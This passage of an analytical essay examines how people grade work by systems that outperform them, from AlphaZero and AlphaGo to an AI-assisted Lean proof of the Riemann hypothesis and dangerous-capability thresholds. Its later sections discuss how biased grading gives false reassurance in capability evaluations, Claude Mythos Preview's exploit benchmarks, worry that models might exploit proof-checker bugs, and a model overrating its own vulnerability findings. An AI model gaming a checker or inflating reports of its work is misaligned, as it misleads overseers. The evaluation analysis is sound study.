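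That figure is far too high for chess in general, because the researchers drew the puzzles from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. It may also be too high for these puzzles. Finding a move is harder than recognising its merit, and once the grandmasters had seen AlphaZero's solutions, they called the ideas "clever" and "very nice". They presumably knew that a superhuman program had chosen the moves, so their praise could partly reflect deference. The researchers also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, which no game result confirmed.

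In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so the detour only looks like a waste of time. AlphaZero could then give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

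Schut and colleagues suggest two reasons why grandmasters miss such moves. First, human players have learned which ideas usually matter in a given kind of position, so they may not consider others. AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Second, humans play to beat a particular opponent, who may be short of time or energy, while AlphaZero trained to find the best move. The first reason would also affect graders, because a habit that stops someone from considering a move could make it look wrong when someone else plays it.

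In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. But the parts of a network that match human concepts less well may matter most for its strength. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strong play, encoded them with only 50 to 65% accuracy.

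### Ranking players that nobody can grade

Nobody has to understand a chess program's moves to measure its strength. Programs play each other, and the results determine their ratings. The usual system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

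E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 400 points above B, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The two versions of AlphaZero that supplied the puzzle positions were only 75 points apart, so the stronger one had an expected score of about 61% against the other.

After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. With K = 10, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. A player whose rating is too high scores less than predicted, so the rating falls until the predictions match the results.

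The formula also works in reverse. If A scores a fraction s of the available points, the estimated gap is

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s))

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, although five games are far too few for a precise estimate. A later version beat its predecessor 100–0. The formula gives no finite answer when s = 1, so this result shows only that the lead was very large.

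To measure a large lead, testers need opponents of intermediate strength. If A scores 91% against B, and B scores 91% against C, then A is about 800 Elo points above C and should score about 99% against it. Humans are too weak to serve as the stronger intermediate opponents. As Manheim points out, a grandmaster who plays a program can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly or vastly better.

Matches between programs also avoid the effect of human nerves. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* estimates that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played about 200 rating points below his usual form against the computer Deep Blue. A player that far below form would be expected to score only 24% against someone who is normally their equal, so a single match against a human can greatly overstate a program's lead.

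Once game results have shown which programs are strongest, those programs can grade individual moves. This is why KataGo's evaluations of moves 37 and 78 count as evidence, though stronger programs can later revise them. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* describes how today's software identifies moves in AlphaGo's early games that looked solid at the time but were inefficient.

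### Losing to a player you don't understand

In *8 years later* (2024), Lee recalls that he expected an easy victory before the match. Professionals had studied AlphaGo's October games against Fan and found mistakes in them. Some of their confidence was out of date by March because the program had improved.

AlphaGo's results changed the masters' minds faster than studying its moves had. After losing the second game, Lee said he had never felt that he was leading and that AlphaGo had played a "near perfect game", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues*. Some players still had doubts until AlphaGo won the third game. If the two players had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had only a one in eight chance of winning all three. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, also lost to it in May 2017. He told reporters that it had seemed close to human a year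 earlier and now played "like the God of Go" (Fortune, 2017).

Professionals had seen AlphaGo win, so they could accept its strange moves as probably good before they understood them, if they ever did. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on a game AlphaGo played against itself, Fan has to assure readers that one early move isn't a misprint.

This works because a game ends in a result that nobody has to judge, while open-ended advice usually doesn't. Two treatment plans can't compete directly, and a patient who follows one may recover or get worse for unrelated reasons. A clinical trial can compare plans across many patients, but it takes time and covers only treatments that doctors are willing to try. Evaluators could instead ask a person or another model which of two plans is better. The Elo formula could turn those choices into ratings too, but the judge's mistakes would make the ratings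 less accurate.

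## The Riemann hypothesis proof that no one can read

A proof checker is mathematics' counterpart to the final score of a Go game. It is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so people can learn that a proof is correct without understanding it. In November 2026, mathematicians relied on proof checkers to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them could have refereed.

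In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs where it equals zero) have a real part of ½. The zeros control how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files in the programming language Lean, with about 17 million lines and no comments. It also covered the matching hypothesis for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. An attempt at a prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than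 ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge called this document unreadable and didn't publish it. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

### What a proof checker can settle

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a language for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step. The kernel could never have found this proof, but it applies the same rules to every proof, so the result doesn't depend on how far ahead of the kernel the author is.

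People still have to make sure Lean has checked the right statement. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two lines of Lean seem to state this, but they let a, b and c be any natural number, which in Lean includes zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no proof of it could pass. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because a statement that is accidentally too easy can have a valid proof.

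Buzzard lists four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed this statement.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
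|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the conjecture? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
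| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

Only the first question requires a mathematician's judgment, and that judgment was easy here because the statement was short and had been in the library for some time.

A proof can also assume what it should prove. Lean lets users add axioms or leave a gap with a placeholder called "sorry", so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports an independent check for added axioms and gaps, which found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

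The blog post Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions critics' complaints that some of the proof's intermediate definitions were vacuous. The result would stand even if they were, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel has checked every step leading to it. A vacuous definition can make a lemma trivially true, but the kernel would still reject any later step that the lemma didn't justify.

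The checkers might have bugs. Breitner, who wrote one of them, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs this year, and people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He hasn't yet seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, including Breitner's, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

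A few of the slowest checks were still running on November 22, according to Maier, and Buzzard was waiting for one of them. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems that was about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein ran the full set of checks on it, and all six kernels had accepted it by the next day.

### When "checked in Lean" means less

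The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to state in Lean. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved in Lean a theorem that classifies all finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

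Readers may also assume that a checker has confirmed more than it has. Of the results OpenAI released in October, 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved more, so a reader who took it as confirmation of the conjecture would make an unforced false acceptance.

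A complete Lean proof doesn't verify the accompanying text unless the two match. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. The paper shows that the solution's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. In such a case, the Lean proof can establish the theorem even if the written proof is wrong.

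Proof checkers can fail to reach a verdict too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but more hardware can't help a human referee who can't follow a proof.

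### What referees would have done with the prose

Suppose Lean didn't exist and Alpöge had sent a journal his 250,000 pages. A referee who read 50 pages a day for 250 days a year would need 20 years. A hundred referees could split the work and finish in about ten weeks, but each would have to trust the other ninety-nine, and they could easily miss an error where one referee's part relied on another's.

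A second, much shorter manuscript, at 940 pages, was released on the same day. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), the president of the American Mathematical Society posted a proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. According to Number 10, Conrad has said that the manuscript needs major revision before experts can judge whether the method works.

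So a willing expert had spent months on a text less than 1/250 as long as Alpöge's without reaching a verdict. The comparison is imperfect because Masullo's draft was unfinished and may be wrong, and Conrad was helping to improve it as well as checking it. But Masullo had a reader, and without Lean, Alpöge would have struggled to find anyone to start reading the proof.

Maier points out that every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong. If one claim in a thousand were correct, a mathematician who dismissed every claim unread would be right 99.9% of the time, with a false rejection rate of 100%. Dismissing them is a sensible use of time, and the decision depends on the history of the problem and hardly at all on how strange the proof looks. Reputation changes the odds somewhat. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as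 Persiflage (2026) doubted Masullo's proof partly because of reports about earlier claims, and called doubt the healthy response to any claim of this kind. Alpöge had a strong record, so some specialists would probably have opened his manuscript.

I doubt they'd have got far.

The manuscript drew on most of modern number theory, and even its author hadn't mastered all of it. On the day of the release, Chu (2026) argued in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* that peer review would be nearly impossible without a prose version of reasonable length, and that mathematicians have no established way to reward people for digesting someone else's work.

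The proof would probably get no verdict. A few specialists would read some pages, find them tedious and stop, without being able to name a false step. Under the two-part argument, experts would instead study a far superior model's work and judge it wrong. An evaluator who left the proof out of the score would have no record of a disagreement to investigate.

The proof might never have reached a referee. Alpöge withheld the prose because he thought it unfit to post. Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash, and argues that a proof is now separate from its author's understanding. If authors followed Conrad's rule, correct proofs that they didn't fully understand would go unpublished.

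Some people rejected the proof outright. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a critic from outside the field who announced a potentially fatal flaw on the day of the release and insisted two days after the certification that the code didn't prove the hypothesis. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated the claim. This was a false rejection, but it came from people who couldn't assess the proof and, in many cases, already distrusted AI companies. The specialists mostly waited for the checkers. In this respect the case differs from AlphaGo's move 37, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake, although *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the two.

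The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object on other grounds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand. By that standard the Lean code is not a proof, even though every step is valid. Mathematicians have good reasons to want understanding, but a grader who fails work because people can't understand it is no longer measuring whether the work is correct.

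### How much of the problem was length

The proof's outline is less strange than its size suggests. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), nearly all the difficulty lies in one estimate, which shows that a certain sum over the primes up to x stays below roughly x^0.5 across long ranges of x. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would make the sum reach roughly x^0.6. When x is 10²⁰, that is a hundred times too large, so no such zero can exist. The same reasoning excludes every zero to the right of the critical line, and because the zeros are symmetric about the line, there are none to the left either.

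A specialist could probably have checked those last steps in prose without knowing whether the estimate was true. As of November 22, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had a similar gap. It derived the hypothesis from the main estimate and reduced that estimate to thirteen further claims, but did not fully prove any of them.

The rewritten Lean proof is about 220 times shorter than the original. If the prose shrank by the same factor, it would come to roughly 1,100 pages, a little longer than Masullo's draft. Much of the original's unreadability therefore came from poor writing, which a model can fix, rather than from the depth of its ideas. But people don't necessarily understand a proof better because it is shorter. Shortly after the release, Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*,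 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them and put this one last.

### Hard to find and hard to recognise

Two earlier results from 2026 show that a discovery can be extremely hard to make but much easier to recognise. The first is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge announced it over the summer and credited Anthropic's Fable model with finding it.

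The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and the map from (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

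A single map refutes the Jacobian conjecture if it has a constant non-zero determinant but sends two different points to the same place, because such a map has no inverse. Readers can check this by multiplying out the determinant and substituting the two points, so they could grade the model's answer with algebra however far ahead of them the model was. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example was extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

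The other result is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI released in October. Under this weaker hypothesis, the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur, but need not all lie on a line. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one relies on hidden connections between old ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

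Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered some of the techniques in the proof and were among the number theorists who worked to understand it. They recognized the techniques but were surprised by how the proof combined them. This is a counterexample to the idea that experts will reject a superior model's work because it takes an unexpected route. It also suggests that they might reject such work if the techniques were unfamiliar too.

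| Work | Form | How people checked it | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | A polynomial map | Direct calculation | Very short |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | A paper that combines known ideas | Specialists read it | Within about two weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Proof checkers | One day |
| Masullo's draft | 940 pages of prose | A specialist read it for months | None by late November |

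The full Riemann hypothesis implies the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so it is at least as hard to prove. Yet its proof got a verdict sooner, because it was in a form a computer could check. Whether graders can recognise correct work therefore depends on more than the capability gap. A sufficiently capable model can itself make grading easier by translating its work into a checkable form, as Claude did here, but only where such a form exists.

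People can also recognise a result without drawing the right conclusion from it. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035. By then specialists had already unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof and graded the model's work correctly, but forecasters still underestimated what would come next.

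### Proofs nobody hears about

The three successes in the table are famous because somebody recognised them. If specialists had ignored a fourth correct proof, or dismissed it after ten pages, it wouldn't be there. We therefore can't tell from the public record whether mathematicians miss one in a hundred correct proofs by AI or half of them.

These results also drew unusual attention because they were famous. Dozens of volunteers compiled the Riemann proof within a day, some on university servers. A correct proof of a minor lemma, with no Lean code and no famous conjecture in its title, would probably get one reader at most. Chu notes that people have yet to absorb an enormous number of even the machine-checked results in OpenAI's October release.

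Researchers could measure the missing rate directly. They could take theorems that Lean has confirmed, give referees only the prose proofs, and mix in versions with a serious error added. The referees would not know which proofs had been altered, and they could answer "cannot tell". The original prose would have to match the Lean code step by step. Otherwise, a referee who correctly found a fault in the prose would be counted as rejecting a sound proof. If the proofs varied in length and strangeness, researchers could also separate the proofs that referees judge wrong from those they never finish reading.

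## When a biased score changes the verdict on a dangerous capability

Before a company releases a model, it has to decide whether the model is dangerous, often by comparing test results with a threshold. A biased score leads to a wrong decision only if the true success rate and the measured score are on opposite sides of that threshold.

Suppose a grader of dangerous-capability tests makes errors at the same rates as Qwen3-14B in the solar-cell study, accepting 10.3% of wrong outputs and rejecting 16.6% of correct ones. A model with a true success rate of 15% would score 21%, which is a false alarm if the threshold is 20%. A model with a true rate of 80% would score 69%, which is false reassurance if the threshold is 70%. A model with a true rate of 60% would score 54%. That error is about 6 points, as in the false alarm, but it doesn't change the verdict if the threshold is 50%.

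Substituting the threshold for the measured score in the correction formula gives the true rate at which a model appears to reach the threshold. Every model whose true rate lies between that rate and the threshold gets the wrong verdict.

| Threshold | True rate at which the measured score reaches it | True rates that get the wrong verdict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 13–20% | False alarm |
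| 38% | 38% | Practically none | None |
| 50% | 54% | 50–54% | False reassurance |
| 70% | 82% | 70–82% | False reassurance |
| 90% | Never | 90–100% | False reassurance |

The 90% threshold is out of reach because even a perfect model would score only 83%.

If the error rates stay the same as models improve, a given threshold can produce false alarms or false reassurance, but not both. Thresholds below the crossing point of 38% produce only false alarms, because scores reach them too early, and thresholds above it produce only false reassurance, because scores reach them too late. (If the outputs are evidence of safety, the reverse is true.) The predicted drift from false alarms to false reassurance will happen only if developers rely on higher thresholds as models improve or graders start rejecting more correct work. If this grader rejected 40% of a much stronger model's correct outputs,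 even a perfect model would score 60% and could never reach the 70% threshold.

### Work that experts can still grade

The main objection to the drift argument is that a model far beyond human experts can also do the work experts do. When a test asks for something experts already know how to do, they can check the answer against methods they trust. So the model should still cross any threshold set at or below expert level, even if graders misjudge its best work.

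Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Experts can grade 70 of them, wrongly rejecting 5% of the correct answers, but they reject every answer to the other 30. A model that solves all 100 tasks scores 66.5%. Grading bias has lowered its score by 33.5 percentage points, yet it still easily passes a threshold of 50%, though it would fail one of 70%.

Assessors also often want to know whether a model can do something at all, and a few recognised successes may be enough to show that it can. Even if graders rejected 75% of correct outputs, the rate implied by the grandmasters' attempts at AlphaZero's puzzles, they would reject ten correct outputs in a row only about 6% of the time, provided their mistakes were independent. They might well not be, since a grader who believes a method can't work will reject it every time.

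The objection is weaker when a better model would answer an ordinary question differently. Manheim's doctors reject a treatment because it contradicts their guidelines, although they routinely treat such patients. Evaluators can reduce the risk of wrongly rejecting an answer by asking for a known method or checking the result against a reference.

The objection clearly applies to a threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives people with basic training meaningful help to create "known biological or chemical threats". Specialists already know what correct help would look like, so a superhuman model should easily be able to show them that it can help.

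### Thresholds for work nobody has done

False reassurance is more likely when a threshold requires something new or something beyond the best experts. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", is largely of this type. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

| Threshold | Wording | What could settle it besides expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
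| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Nothing that anyone could safely carry out |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, first route | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Running the attacks |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, second route | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | A simulation, which shows whether a strategy works but not whether it is new |
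| OpenAI, AI research | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a sustained fivefold speed-up | Measured progress, for the speed-up only |

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about. A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of the two criteria.

OpenAI's threshold for AI research uses a leading indicator, whether reviewers judge the model to be a superhuman scientist, and a lagging one, a measured speed-up. The speed-up lags because it has to last for several months before it counts. If reviewers failed to recognise a superhuman scientist, the measured speed-up would eventually show the mistake, but by then the capability would have been in use for months.

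Anthropic's thresholds raise similar problems. According to the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), the threshold for AI research once referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A later version clarified that this means doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic revised its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* paraphrases the new version as requiring that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. This makes expert ratings, like those for Claude Mythos 5.1, very important.

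Both companies judge their own models. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can ask for outside opinions but doesn't have to. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

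This procedure is better at catching false alarms than false reassurance. When a score is suspiciously high, the Safety Advisory Group can order a deeper investigation, including outside tests and interviews with experts. When no automated test reaches its threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A grader that marks too much correct work as wrong could therefore prevent the investigation that would have exposed the mistake.

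It is also unclear how many specialists OpenAI has for this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the company's verdicts now have fewer automatic consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still commits to a minimum set of protections when a model reaches its chemical or biological thresholds, but some former commitments are now only recommendations for the whole industry.

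### Claude Mythos Preview's exploits

Cybersecurity is a good test of these concerns because some of the work has an independent check and some of it doesn't. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company released it only to selected organisations, to help them repair their own software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of two skills. One is finding vulnerabilities, flaws that weaken a program's security. The other is writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something forbidden, such as taking over the machine.

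Testers can check an exploit by running it. Carlini and colleagues write that they are "very confident in the correctness of the exploits" but less confident in their own understanding of them. Some of the exploits attack the core of the Linux operating system, which is not their specialty, but when they ran Mythos Preview's program, it gave them full control of the computer. Mythos Preview also produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

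*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes *ExploitBench*, which removes opinion from grading almost entirely. The benchmark uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A program checks for 16 abilities and repeats the hardest checks with memory arranged differently each time, so a model can't pass by copying an address that happened to work once. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same software, although one did it twice with its own company's tools.

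One of these exploits shows why the automatic check matters. Publicly known exploits for a 2023 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once discussed the plan it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they "quickly dismissed" it because it was so complex. They may have meant only that it wasn't worth the trouble. But if Mythos Preview had submitted only a written plan, two of the people best qualified to grade it might have marked it down.

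A related benchmark, *ExploitGym*, has a grading rule that makes a model look less dangerous than it is. A model has to break into a program and retrieve a secret code, which proves that the attack worked. A second model then decides whether the attack used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved the code on 226 tasks but got credit for only 157, because the other 69 attacks used a different flaw. The rule makes sense for measuring how well a model exploits a particular flaw, but an attack can do harm whichever flaw it uses.

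Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some commentators initially saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this to tests that were too easy to separate the two models and to results from an early version of Mythos Preview. Both led people to underestimate the model, but neither was a grading error.

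The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The institute ran its own tests, so the conclusion about exploits doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

### The flaws it found

Some vulnerabilities also have a nearly perfect check. If a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, a tool called Address Sanitizer detects it. When Anthropic used this tool to check flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all 112 reports Anthropic sent were correct. Logic bugs, such as a login page that can let in a stranger, have no such check, so confirming one requires somebody who knows what the program was supposed to do.

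People also have to judge how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that human reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. This agreement would be weaker evidence if the reviewers had seen the model's rating before choosing their own.

Later results were less favorable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 flaws in open-source software the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, judged 90.6% of them to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. If the reviewers were right, the model had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws.

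The volunteers and companies that maintain the software were harsher still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated about five months into the project. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. By then Anthropic's public list contained 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones, which led Garrity to question the company's claim that more than 90% were real. Garrity works for a security company, and a withdrawal doesn't always mean the flaw wasn't real, but the disagreement about severity is too large to ignore.

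It isn't obvious who is right about severity. Maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the flaw, but they can also underestimate it. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FreeBSD, an operating system. They might have thought from reading the code that a standard defence made one flaw harmless, but Mythos Preview's working exploit showed that the defence didn't apply there. A reviewer who only read the report could have wrongly rejected it.

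Most of the findings had no verdict because reviewers didn't have time for them. By May, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and 4,450 of these were still waiting for a full review. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the others as high or critical. If the rest were confirmed at the same rate, the total would be nearly 3,900. An assessor who counted only confirmed flaws would have credited the model with less than a third of its probable total, even though the reviewers could presumably have understood most of the work.

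Even a perfect count of real flaws wouldn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. The model reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a heavily audited program, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear, and that the model is probably better mostly at avoiding false reports and judging severity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that the model finds flaws better than others do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

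| Question about Mythos Preview | How people answered it | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Do its exploits work? | They ran them | Very firm |
| Does it write exploits better than earlier models? | Automatic scoring of the same tasks | Firm, though the size of the lead is uncertain |
| Are the flaws it reports real? | A detection tool for memory errors, human review for the rest | Firm for memory errors, fairly firm for the rest |
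| Are those flaws serious? | Human judgment | Disputed |
| Does it find flaws better than earlier models? | Counts of published flaws, with spending also rising | Unclear |

The case supports the view that conclusions are weaker without an independent check. It offers little evidence that experts fail to recognise superhuman work, because in most of the recorded disagreements the model had overrated its own findings. Reviewers would have found it harder to notice when the model underrated a flaw, since they mainly checked flaws it had already rated as serious.

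### Counting doubt as danger

In August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra met one of its Critical thresholds, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. By September it had more evidence, and it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

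That is evidence against the strongest form of the drift, in which graders can't recognise any ability beyond their own. But OpenAI explained the decision by saying that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems with little guidance. This matches the first route in the threshold, which testers can check by running exploits. The decision therefore doesn't show that anyone could recognise a new weapon or a superhuman scientist in the same way.

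OpenAI's August decision also shows that a developer can avoid false reassurance before it reaches a verdict. The company took precautions while the question was open, so for a few weeks it risked a false alarm rather than false reassurance. Anthropic did something similar in February. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

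Such precautions depend on somebody having doubts. A reviewer who can't follow a plan may say so, and the company can then assume that the plan would work. But if the reviewer is confident that a working plan would fail, nobody has a reason to take precautions.

### What a passed test can show

Mahran's partition theory, published in October 2026, explains why a test can't put an upper limit on a model's ability. The theory describes both the grader and the model by the differences they can perceive. For example, a radiologist who can tell three kinds of scan apart partitions the scans into three groups, while a model that can tell ten kinds apart partitions them into ten.

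Suppose each of the radiologist's three groups of scans is made up of several of the model's ten. She can then test whether the model distinguishes her three groups. If it can't tell two of them apart, it has to give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong when they need different answers. If it answers correctly every time, she learns that it distinguishes at least her three groups, but she can't tell whether it distinguishes all ten.

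Mahran makes this precise with an "echo test". The grader sends an input, and the model passes if the grader can't distinguish its output from that input. A model that passes for every possible input must perceive every difference the grader perceives. Mahran proves that no other test this grader can mark would reveal more about what the model perceives.

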